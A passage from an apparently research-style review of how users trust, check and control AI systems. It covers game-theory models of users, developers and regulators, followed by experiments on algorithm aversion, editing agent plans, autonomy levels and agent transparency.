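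At ε = 0.1, checking becomes worthwhile as soon as a few developers turn unsafe, so users respond early. At ε = 0.5, they have no reason to respond until half of the developers are unsafe, so large swings are possible. At ε = 1, a constant checker loses 1.08 a round to an unsafe developer, more than the 0.8 a blind adopter loses. Distrusting is still the best strategy, but only while the share of unsafe developers is within a range of four percentage points. Above that range, users do best to give up altogether.

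One reported result does not fit these payoffs. In the run with a low checking cost, developers moved quickly towards safety. Trusters earn more than distrusters once more than half of developers are safe, so trusters should have become more common than distrusters. Instead, distrusters became the most common, and the payoff table does not explain why.

Two other methods gave broadly similar results. In finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers, where chance also affects who copies whom, trusters and distrusters were the most common users when a check cost up to about 0.2. Adding these two strategies raised adoption at every cost of checking. Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations with Q-learning, in which players learn by trial and error from their own payoffs instead of copying others. Cooperation survived higher checking costs among these learners. At ε = 1, enough trusters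 remained to keep developers from turning unsafe, and cooperation collapsed only at ε = 2. The cost at which cooperation breaks down thus depends on how people learn, and nobody has measured that for real users and developers.

### Three long-run regimes and the role of penalties

The analysis of very large populations yields three states that can persist once a population reaches them.

| Long-run regime | Condition for stability |
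|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, developers are unsafe | Unsafe systems harm their users |
| Everybody adopts, developers are unsafe | Unsafe systems still benefit their users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Everybody adopts, developers are safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

With a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, the third regime is not stable. If every user adopted blindly, an unsafe developer would earn 3.9 and a safe one 3.5. Safety in the run with a low checking cost therefore depends on users who keep checking, and they earn slightly less than blind adopters while nearly all developers are safe. A small ε reduces that disadvantage but does not remove it, so checkers still disappear, though slowly. The payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which about 11% of users check and the rest adopt blindly, and the population circles around it. Bashir and colleagues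 exclude such mixtures from their list of equilibria, but they are possible at least with these values.

With a penalty of 0.6, an unsafe developer would earn 3.4 from a blind adopter, less than a safe one does, so developers would stay safe even if nobody checked. But no penalty would get a population to adopt again once it has stopped, because the penalty applies only when somebody uses the system. Without customers, an unsafe developer pays nothing, while a safe one still pays 0.5.

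The model assumes a penalty but leaves out who imposes it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) added regulators as a third population with interests of their own. In its basic version, a regulator always earned more by cutting corners, so safe development did not take hold however severe the nominal punishment. One remedy was to reward regulators who caught unsafe developers. The other was to let users see a regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI under a bad one, which gave regulators a reason to do their job as long as regulating was not too expensive.

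### Whether distrust itself keeps developers safe

Distrust can support cooperation when users are free to leave. A developer that can lose customers has a reason to treat them well, and users who can leave risk less by trying a system. The same idea appears in the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either player may walk away for a payoff lower than that of mutual cooperation but higher than that of mutual defection. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) describes how cooperation survives in this game through a cycle. Defectors displace cooperators, players who walk away displace defectors, and cooperators then displace those who walk away.

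The last step of that cycle can fail in Bashir and colleagues' model. In the optional game, a cooperator whose partner leaves gets the same payoff as anyone who leaves, so she loses nothing by being ready to cooperate. A safe developer without users, by contrast, loses 0.5 a round. Safety can benefit developers again only if at least 14% of users are willing to adopt, and no user gains from adopting first while nearly all developers are unsafe. Partial withdrawal by users can therefore bring developers back to safety, but once almost all users have left, developers stay unsafe and users stay away.

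The payoffs also show that users discipline unsafe developers by leaving. Distrusters, trusters and constant checkers all leave after the first bad round, so an unsafe developer earns the same 0.39 from each. The distruster's special rule is to check less once she has given up, which saves her money but does not reduce the developer's payoff further. The rule helps discipline developers only indirectly, by making vigilance affordable when most developers are unsafe, which is when constant checking costs the most for the least return.

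The separate effect of the distrusting strategy is unknown because Bashir and colleagues did not remove it alone. When they ran the model without both trusters and distrusters, the pattern was much the same. Developers behaved safely when users lost no payoff by checking (ε = 0), users and developers cycled between strategies when the loss was larger, and safety collapsed at ε = 1. The model therefore supports the claim that checking combined with a readiness to leave sustains cooperation, which is narrower than the claim that distrust sustains it. Trust and distrust are two ways for users to combine checking with a readiness to leave while losing less payoff.

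The distruster's willingness to return has not really been tested either, because no developer changes its policy during the ten rounds. A distruster who has given up on a developer therefore never finds it safe at a later check, so the payoffs don't include any effect of developers reforming or users forgiving them.

### A dilemma between users

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a related problem in which the developer is not a player. Hila also gives users five strategies, but all five are ways of working with an AI system rather than giving it up. Users may rebuild the AI's reasoning for themselves, develop the result jointly with it, audit each output before using it, check more carefully when the stakes are higher, or accept outputs by default. They switch between these strategies depending on how competent the AI seems, which errors they notice and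 how burdensome checking feels.

The dilemma arises between users. Each can work responsibly, checking where it matters, or delegate for speed, and the payoffs have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Delegating while others check is best for the individual, but everyone is worse off when all delegate than when all check, because undetected errors spread through work on which others rely. Hila writes the benefit of delegating when n people do so as

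U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take and r is the gain from doing as others do. Beyond some level of adoption, P falls as errors accumulate and people lose the skill to spot them. The term rn keeps growing, so people may go on delegating while the results get worse. Hila calls this *sociotechnical lock-in*.

In both models, people who check also benefit those who don't, but the models differ in what happens when too few people check. In Bashir and colleagues' model, developers turn unsafe, which harms blind adopters directly and makes checking worthwhile again, at least while it takes little effort. Hila's model has no such correction, because users who stop checking save time while much of the harm falls on others. Hila therefore proposes norms agreed through discussion, and institutions that require disclosure, records of where a result came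 from, and audits. Hila's argument has no numerical payoffs, so it describes how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a case where the person who checks the AI's work does not bear the full harm of a failure. A worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and her employer loses more from a failure than she does. In the main example, she succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If doing the task herself takes her 2 units of effort and she cannot detect AI errors at all, then by the paper's formulas delegating raises her payoff from 2.5 to 3.1 but lowers her employer's benefit from 6.9 to 4.9. If she is good at detecting errors, she delegates and checks, and her employer's benefit can rise to about 8.6. The worker who cannot detect errors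 checks too little for her employer's purposes because checking does nothing for her, not because she is biased or careless.

### What the argument takes for granted

Withdrawal disciplines developers only if the users who can check a system are also the ones it harms, as Huang and colleagues' example illustrates. Those users must also be better off leaving than staying. When Bashir and colleagues changed the risk factor from −0.2 to 0.2, so that an unsafe system still did its users some good, people kept adopting and only strong penalties made developers act safely. Many real products may likewise be useful every day and harmful only occasionally or to other people.

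Checks must also reveal the truth, including to people who no longer use the system. Hila doubts that developers have enough incentive to make such checks possible, because they can raise usage more easily with fluent, confident output than with evidence that users can verify. Journalists and other commentators might do the checking instead. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds them to the game, where they investigate developers and advise users. When their reporting was always accurate, developers came to act safely without formal regulation. When commentators pursued their own interests and had little to gain from being right or to lose from being wrong, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

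This model excludes developers that behave well until users relax and then cut corners, as the exploiter does in the model of Perret and colleagues. By the payoffs above, a developer that was safe for three rounds and unsafe afterwards would average 2.4 a round from a truster and 3.78 from a blind adopter. If all other users were trusters, this developer would earn more than a safe one once about 80% of users adopted blindly. The share of users who must check would then rise from 11% to 20%, still a minority. The result also depends on there being ten rounds, since a developer that deals with each user only once loses nothing when that user leaves.

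Finally, users have to be able to leave, and what they find has to be their reason for leaving. Some evidence suggests that consumers can leave. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in which paying customers often switched or cancelled. But a customer who leaves for a better model pushes developers to improve their models, which may or may not make them safer. The QuitGPT campaign, described in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026), is closer to organised distrust, but it objects to OpenAI's power and influence rather than to bad experiences with the product. Leaving is harder at work, where an employee who finds errors in the system her company has chosen can check it more often but usually cannot cancel the contract.

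## Experiments that give people control over an algorithm or a teammate

The first experiments on how people use algorithms, like Bashir and colleagues' model, let people accept or reject a system but not correct it. When researchers let people correct the algorithm slightly, many more were willing to use it. Later experiments gave people control over agents that act on their own, and the results were less consistent.

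### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) set out to solve a problem they had found in a 2015 study. Participants in that study earned money for accuracy and chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Most chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had watched it perform, and so had seen it err, were much more likely to choose the human. This *algorithm aversion*, as the researchers called it, occurred even when participants had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

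Dietvorst and colleagues explain in an earlier draft that people in the 2015 study thought algorithms were better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes and detecting exceptions. Someone with these beliefs might accept an imperfect algorithm if she could step in when it seemed to have missed an exception.

The algorithm in the new experiments was a statistical model that predicted how well high-school students had done in a standardised maths test. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real students from nine facts about each. They knew that the model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a bonus of $5 if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error.

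Before they began, most participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts and using their own for all 20 students. The groups differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. A fourth group didn't have to choose, and its members saw each forecast and used it as they liked. The second experiment took place online and paid a maximum bonus of 50 cents. A supplementary experiment offered some participants forecasts from another person, who was not an expert, instead of the model's.

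| Experiment | Participants | Chose the forecasts when they could not change them | Chose the forecasts when they could change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 288 | 32% | 76% (each by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (ten of the 20 by any amount) |
| Second | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Supplementary, model's forecasts | 2,014 in both supplementary groups | 46% | 69% (up to 5 percentiles) |
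| Supplementary, a person's forecasts | | 21% | 41% (up to 5 percentiles) |

Permission to change a model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share of people who chose the model from 47% to 68%, although the permission was worth almost nothing. Even perfect adjustments would have reduced an average error of 17.5 percentiles only to 15.5, and both errors earn 20 cents under the payment rule. People who had the permission changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust a person's forecasts had about the same effect on whether they chose those forecasts, so the preference for control does not seem to be specific to machines.

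Participants who could change the forecasts were also more accurate and earned more, because more of them used the model, which predicted better than they did. The third experiment, with 818 people online, confirmed that the changes themselves did not help. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned everyone a method for the first round of ten forecasts. People who had to use the model unchanged made smaller errors than those who could change its forecasts freely, and errors of about the same size as those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles.

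After this round, participants learned how large their average error had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some way, although they had seen it err. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who could only accept its forecasts. Those who had adjusted it were also more confident in the model relative to themselves.

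This result suggests that giving people control over a system can lead them to rely on it later without using that control. Dietvorst and colleagues point out a weakness in this result. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they got no feedback on how well they would have done. Those who adjusted the forecasts did get feedback on their own work, and may have learned more about their own limits than about the model's strengths.

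### Replications and control over the process

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task and a newer kind of model. Their 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour, and could earn up to £5 for accurate predictions. The model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average. Among participants who could shift each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to take its predictions as they were.

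Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of the participants a set of curves showing how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions. They call this transparency, but it is closer to what this report calls explanation. The curves made no significant difference to how many people chose the model (63.9% with the curves and 60.2% without). They also did not change the effect of being able to adjust the predictions. A small benefit remains possible, since the researchers estimated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the curves only once, before they knew that they would have to choose.

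The claim that human adjustments are useless needs qualifying, because 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Some people can evidently correct a model's errors when they see its output and know the subject reasonably well. People are more likely to have that knowledge about bicycle hire than about the maths scores of strangers.

Reluctance to follow algorithms persists with newer AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the US public and a sample from the military academy at West Point used advice when identifying aeroplanes. Both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (45.1% and 44.4%), and did so more often than they accepted wrong advice. But this study counts every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues used the term for a loss of willingness to use an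 algorithm after seeing it err.

In all these forecasting experiments, people changed the algorithm's output. Researchers call this *outcome control* and distinguish it from *process control*, in which people influence how the algorithm produces its output. Cheng and Chouldechova compared the two in 2023, and Bohlen and colleagues cite them as finding that letting people choose the training algorithm can reduce aversion. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), drawing on earlier research, also reports that control over which model is used and its settings can raise satisfaction and lead people to make fewer adjustments afterwards. People are often good at avoiding the worst model, even though they may not pick the best one.

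The distinction between controlling an outcome and controlling the process matters more when an AI acts over many rounds. A firefighter who corrects the robot's mark on one room changes one outcome. If she tells it to treat every dusty room as unsearched, she changes the process, which affects all later rooms. Process control therefore takes less effort per round, but one bad instruction can do more damage.

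### Editing and approving an agent's plan

A language-model agent offers both kinds of control because it can write a plan in ordinary language before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. The agent handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. It first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each step into an action, such as a call to a booking service.

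He and colleagues varied who controlled each stage. Some participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps of the plan, while others had to accept it. Similarly, some supervised the execution step by step and could approve each proposed action, comment on it so that the agent tried again, or specify a different action themselves. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who supervised the execution stepped in at least once.

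Giving people control improved the results only when the stage they controlled had errors to fix. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent then carried out only one of them. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The alarm task needed no correction.

| What the person controlled | Plan quality, all tasks (1–5) | Correct results, all tasks | Currency (faulty plan) | Trip (good plan, faulty execution) | Alarm (good plan) |
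|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% | 0% | 6% | 95% |
| Execution | 3.8 | 53% | 0% | 23% | 89% |
| Plan | 3.6 | 47% | 10% | 3% | 75% |
| Plan and execution | 3.7 | 56% | 13% | 22% | 82% |

Editing made plans slightly worse on average, mostly because people spoiled good ones, including all three that had been perfect. Newer agents make fewer elementary planning mistakes, so editing their plans will probably help less often and do harm more often. Control might still be valuable when people want something they haven't told the agent, but the tasks did not test this.

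Neither kind of control significantly changed how much people said they trusted the agent, and neither made their trust better calibrated. In the study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. In the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, trust was calibrated in only 3–27% of answers, depending on the task and group. Most people found the flawed plans convincing, including those assigned to edit them. Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

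These results do not contradict the forecasting experiments, in which Dietvorst et al. measured whether people chose to use the model. He et al. gave everyone the agent, so control could not affect whether people adopted it. They also gave each person six different tasks, which offered little chance to learn where the agent tended to fail. Their study does show that people who check every step can still miss errors, as can developers who approve or interrupt the actions of coding agents.

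### Directing agents in simulated missions

In games, a person and an agent can work at the same time, as the firefighter and her robot do. *Directability's influence on human-agent trust*, by Jiang, Verhagen and colleagues, reports a bachelor's student project at Delft University of Technology during the COVID-19 pandemic. Twelve people each played four rounds of a game in which they and a simple scripted agent collected coloured blocks from nine rooms. In one round, they could not send the agent any messages. In the other three, they could send commands to enter a room, suggestions that the agent followed only some of the time, or warnings to stay out. The order of the rounds varied between players.

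After each round, players rated their trust in the agent on a five-point scale. The average was 1.95 without messages, 2.69 with warnings, 2.94 with suggestions and 3.10 with commands. Only suggestions and commands had significantly higher ratings than no messages, and the three kinds of message did not differ significantly from one another.

The players may have trusted the agent more simply because it did its job better. Without instructions, this agent chose rooms at random, so a player who knew where the right block was could greatly improve its performance by directing it. Trust scores also averaged 1.09 points higher in rounds that players won than in rounds they lost.

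Jiang and colleagues also measured trust by counting the player's visits to a room with a tiger, which could harm her but not the agent. They took each visit as a sign that she did not trust the agent to go instead. Players went in 1.33 times per round without messages, 1.00 times with warnings, 0.75 times with commands and 0.67 times with suggestions, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.057). The measure is also questionable because a player who cannot send messages cannot order the agent into the room, so she may go in herself however much she trusts it.

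Another Delft student project reversed the roles, with an agent giving orders to 20 students in a search-and-rescue game and only tips to another 20. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall trustworthiness, a score that combined the students' ability, their helpfulness towards the agent and whether they did what they had said they would. Both projects are small and give weak evidence. The second is also about how people behave towards an agent that directs them, rather than how much they trust an agent they can direct.

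Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four ways of dividing decisions between a person and a team of agents. Their 41 participants supervised four simulated drones that flew over a desert town, photographed soldiers and equipment, and helped to classify them as friendly, enemy or neutral. Every participant flew a five-minute mission at each of the four levels of autonomy:

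- At the *manual* level, the drones found targets and the person classified them.
- At the *advice* level, the drones also suggested a classification, but the person still had to select one.
- At the *consent* level, the drones selected the classification and the person confirmed or changed it.
- At the *veto* level, the drones classified targets without waiting, and the person could change the result afterwards.

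The drones were about 92% reliable throughout, both at finding targets and, where they also classified them, at classification. Participants could also take photographs themselves if they thought a drone had missed something, and Rebensky and colleagues counted these photographs as a sign of distrust. Participants took the most at the advice level, followed by the consent level.

The evidence that autonomy affected distrust is weak. The test that covered both trust ratings and photographs was not significant (p = 0.06). In separate tests, the photographs differed significantly (p = 0.039) but the trust ratings did not. Before the analysis, Rebensky and colleagues removed six people with unusually high or low trust ratings or numbers of photographs, which could have affected these results.

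The number of photographs participants take also depends on more than distrust, since those who have to classify every target have less time to take their own. However, workload was about as high at the advice level as at the manual level (60.8 and 61.2 on a standard questionnaire), so spare time does not easily explain the difference between those two. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that the wording may have mattered. At the advice level, participants read what a drone "thinks" a target is, whereas at the consent level they read how the drone had "marked" it. The first wording may invite doubt. The drones gave no reasons for their classifications at any level. Other experiments have combined such reasons with different degrees of autonomy.

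Participants identified 89.1% of targets correctly at the consent level, 88.5% with a veto, 85.0% with advice and 84.3% manually. With the veto, they corrected fewer of the drones' wrong classifications and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than with consent. They could correct the drones at both levels, but at the consent level they had to look at each target before the mission record was complete. They also rated consent as the most effective level and advice as the least. With advice, participants still had to do all the manual work and also had to consider a suggestion.

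### Editing a teammate between rounds

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), people could change how a teammate would behave and then play with it again. They played Overcooked-AI, in which a person and an agent share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible by fetching ingredients, filling pots, collecting dishes and serving. The researchers made both players move at the same time so that the agent could not raise the score merely by acting faster than the person.

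Each participant played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the first kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass items to each other. In the second, they could work separately, but passing ingredients across a central counter made it easier to cook soups that mixed onions and tomatoes. These soups earned 50 points, while soups with one ingredient earned 30.

Most of the agents followed a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that leads to a set of possible actions with a probability for each. For example, a tree might have the agent fetch a dish if the pot is full and an onion if it isn't. Paleja and colleagues trained large trees by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards it earns, and then removed the branches that could never affect its behaviour, which left only two or three endpoints per tree. Because the agent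 followed the tree, a person who read it saw the actual rules of the agent's behaviour.

The 50 participants, mostly engineering students, formed five groups of ten.

| Group | Saw the tree between rounds | Change in the agent between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits | Yes | The participant could rewrite the tree |
| Agent retrains | Yes | The agent trained for five minutes on the participant's recent play |
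| Visible tree | Yes | None |
| Hidden tree | No | None |
| Neural network | No tree to see | None |

People who edited the tree could add or remove questions, choose different actions and change their probabilities. They had no time limit and could expand the tree up to 16 endpoints. All participants knew their goal was to score as high as possible in the fourth round.

The neural network, which had trained with many different partners by a method called *fictitious co-play*, was a stronger player than the trees from the beginning. In simulations with an artificial partner, it scored about 403 in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the trees scored 315 and 171. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of being able to understand an agent with the effect of having a better one.

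In the first kitchen, participants' best scores were significantly higher with the neural network than with any of the other four agents. No group improved significantly over the four rounds. Scores in the editing group fell after the first round and rose again in the last. In the third and fourth rounds, several of its members beat the best score that anyone had reached with the neural network. Paleja and colleagues compare the drop to the early conflict that human teams often go through before they agree on a way of working. People may also have made bad edits at first and better ones later.

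Control had clearer effects in the second kitchen. People who edited the tree did significantly better than people who only saw it, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played with the neural network. Only the group that edited the tree and the group whose agent retrained itself improved their scores significantly from the first round to the fourth. People who saw an unchanging tree did not do measurably better than people who didn't see it. No group came close to the 408 points that two scripted agents earned by sharing ingredients.

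People's opinions mostly followed the scores. In the second kitchen, participants who edited the tree found the collaboration more fluent than those with the hidden tree or the retraining agent. But Paleja and colleagues report significant differences in trust only for the neural network, which people trusted more than the hidden tree or the retraining agent. In the first kitchen, opinions did not differ significantly across groups. Participants therefore trusted a strong teammate that they could neither understand nor change at least as much as a weaker one that they could edit.

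Editing also helped some people more than others. Participants who were already familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds in the second kitchen, and participants differed widely in how easy they found the editor to use. With ten people in each group and four rounds in each kitchen, the study was too small and too short to show how far the others might have caught up. An editor that accepts instructions in ordinary language would be easier to use, but people would still have to work out which instructions would help.

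### Better results, a feeling of control or learning by steering

Control could make people more willing to depend on an AI because it improves the results, because people like to have a say, or because steering the system teaches them how it behaves. Most of these experiments cannot separate the three effects. In the Delft game, commands both made the agent more useful and gave players a sense of control, and players learned more in each round about how the agent responded.

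The first two forecasting experiments come closest to isolating the feeling of control. Participants decided whether to use the model before making any forecasts, so learning or better results could not have influenced their choice. They may have expected their adjustments to help, but an adjustment of 2 percentiles could hardly have helped. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants about the model's accuracy and their confidence in it, they found no notable differences between the groups. This fits the hypothesis that an override can raise reliance without raising trust.

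In Paleja and colleagues' retraining group, scores improved although the participants did not choose the changes to the agent. This is some evidence that a team can develop without human control over the agent. The comparison with people who edited their teammate is imperfect, because retraining produced different trees from the ones people wrote. If those people preferred their teammate, they may have enjoyed editing it, or it may have been a better teammate.

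A *yoked* design would solve this problem. Each participant who edits an agent has a partner who receives exactly the same edited agents, round by round, without having chosen the edits. A third group gets an editor that has no effect on the agent. The three explanations then predict different results, compared with people who have no editor and an unchanged agent:

| Group | If better results matter | If the feeling of control matters | If learning by steering matters |
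|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the agent | More reliance | More reliance | Better judgement of when to rely |
| Receives someone else's edits | More reliance | No change | No change |
| Uses an editor that does nothing | No change | More reliance, until people notice | No change |

These predictions assume that people's edits improve the agent. If the edits make it worse, people who care about results should rely on it less, while people who enjoy having a say may go on relying on it. An experimenter could therefore help distinguish these two motives by including an agent that people tend to make worse, such as the one that already had a good plan for setting alarms.

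To test for learning, the experimenter would then take control away and ask everyone to predict what the agent will do in new situations. People who had learned about the agent by steering it should predict its errors better than their yoked partners and check its work mainly where it is likely to fail. If control had only reassured people, they should go back to checking everything or stop using the agent. The third forecasting experiment came close to this test by letting people give up their adjustments after one round, and 30% of those who had been able to make adjustments gave them up. But the participants had learned only their average error, so they had little chance to find out which students the model got wrong.

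## Experiments with teammates that show or explain what they do

In the kitchen game, people who could read their teammate's rules but not change them did not score measurably higher than people who could not see the rules. Other researchers have tested teammates that show or explain what they are doing as they work. Explanations raised trust in several of these experiments and lowered it in one, and in a building game they helped beginners but made experts perform worse. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what people already knew, how busy they were and whether anything had happened that needed explaining.

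### Three levels of agent transparency

In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted what an agent can tell its operator into three levels. They adapted Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. The search robot that leaves the east corridor could send one message at each level:

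| Level | What the agent conveys | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "East corridor half searched. Going to the west stairs." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "There is knocking from the stairs, and the battery allows only one more trip." |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are | "Arrival in two minutes, with a 70% chance of finding someone." |

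By the definitions used here, levels 1 and 3 are transparency and level 2 is explainability. An agent can provide any level without the others, and an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. Later authors define the levels differently. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) classes a cleaning robot's display of its future path as level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put plans at level 1.

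Chen and colleagues expected transparency to make trust more accurate, but not always higher. They also expected it to increase workload, since the operator has more to read.

Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) found higher trust and no extra workload in their experiment. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes how participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three with the robot's uncertainty added.

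Participants trusted the robot more, and predicted its future state better, when its display included all three levels than when it included level 1 alone or levels 1 and 2. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit. Trust therefore rose with the addition of predictions (level 3) rather than reasons (level 2). But this was a weak test of whether reasons increase trust, because even the level 1 display showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning.

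Across their simulation studies, Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that operators performed better with more transparent agents and rated them as more trustworthy. Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that information about a target classifier's accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and performance but slowed decisions and increased workload. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) mentions slower decisions and higher workload as drawbacks of the three-level model.

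### A team of two people and an agent

Most of these experiments pair one person with one agent, but *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) used 19 teams of two students and an agent. Each team searched past crime data from Denver and placed pins on a shared map to represent crime-prevention resources, earning a bonus for the crimes they "caught". The students sat in separate rooms and talked by video call. Each saw different categories of crime, so they had to share what they knew. The scripted agent placed 12 pins in each six-minute round, and either student could move them.

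Eloy and colleagues varied the agent's reliability and transparency over eight rounds. With high transparency, the agent gave a reason for each pin and let the students look up whether its certainty was high or medium. With low transparency, it announced the pin without a reason and listed its certainty as "unknown". The experiment changed explainability and transparency together.

Low transparency reduced trust in the agent by 0.30 points on average (B = −0.30, p < 0.001), almost as much as low reliability did (B = −0.31). Low transparency also reduced trust in the other student (B = −0.13, p = 0.012) and ratings of the team's coordination and planning (B = −0.15, p = 0.001). Low reliability had no significant effect on either.

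Eloy and colleagues conclude that missing communication disrupts cohesion, much as it does in human teams. The students may also have found it harder to settle disagreements. If one student wants to move a pin and neither knows why it is there, the other has little basis for judging the move.

Trust in the other student rose by 0.03 points per round, while trust in the agent did not change significantly. The agent's reliability varied during the session, so the students had no steady performance to learn. The result therefore does not show that people are slow to learn about agents.

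### Whether anything needs explaining

An explanation can matter most when a teammate does something unexpected. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission while counting barrels that might hide explosives. The robot took the planned route over a bridge in a training mission but left the planned route in the second mission. It did so silently for half of the participants, while the others heard regular spoken updates and were told at the turn that the robot had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

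The updates did not affect how trustworthy participants found the robot during training, when everything went to plan and they had already watched a video of the route. When the robot left the route, its ratings fell among those who heard nothing but stayed stable among those who heard the explanation, a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The updates did not measurably increase workload or affect how well people counted barrels. Some of the gap could be due to the voice itself, since the other robot never spoke, but the voice had made no difference in training.

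*Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations lowered trust in an AI teammate during a routine task. The 44 participants, most with some IT experience, set up a small simulated computer network with an "AI" partner that was really a researcher typing from a script. Participants connected the cables and the partner configured the devices. In one exercise, the partner said only when it was starting and finishing a task. In the other, it also showed the commands it was using and explained why it was using them.

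On five-point scales, participants rated the partner that explained less as more trustworthy (1.96 against 1.77) and more competent (1.84 against 1.67). Trust did not differ significantly between the half of participants whose partner asked permission before each action and the half whose partner only announced what it would do. The explanations did not significantly improve participants' reported understanding of the partner's actions, and may have distracted them from their own work.

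This result needs replication for two reasons. First, one of the three trust questions was whether participants felt no need to monitor the agent. A partner that displays its commands may make people feel they should monitor it, which would lower this score even if they thought no worse of the partner. Second, the averages are surprisingly low. On a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), participants apparently rejected the idea that the partner was trustworthy or competent, although it was following a tested script on a beginners' task. If the survey software had recorded the answers in reverse, the finding would be the opposite.

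In discussions afterwards, twelve participants described when they would want explanations. Hauptman and colleagues used their answers to identify four factors that determine a team's "need to know": how confident the AI is, how complex the task is for the individual, how risky it is and whether people can audit the explanation later. Participants also objected to hearing the same thing repeatedly. These views fit both experiments, because the robot's detour was new and risky, while the network commands were routine.

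The wish for an audit record also suggests that detailed explanations may be better given outside the task than during it. Kox and colleagues take up Miller's proposal to move such information to before or after the action. For example, the firefighter could learn in a briefing how the robot chooses its route, hear one sentence if it departs from that route, and read the full record once everyone is out of the building.

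### Expertise and the effort of reading

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had a person and an agent work together in Minecraft to complete a house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The agent could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The agent followed hand-written rules that changed over five phases of the task, so what people learned about it in one phase might not hold in the next.

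People could always watch the agent's view of the game on their screen. Some also saw short phrases describing what the agent was doing and what it inferred the person was doing. Others saw the complete decision tree behind the agent's behaviour, with the active branches highlighted. By this report's definitions, the phrases are closer to transparency, and the tree is an explanation.

In the first experiment, 48 participants watched the game, which stopped every two minutes for questions. Neither the phrases nor the tree improved their knowledge of the current situation, presumably because they could already see both players' views. The extra information did improve the higher levels of awareness, which are understanding how the agent decides and predicting what it will do next.

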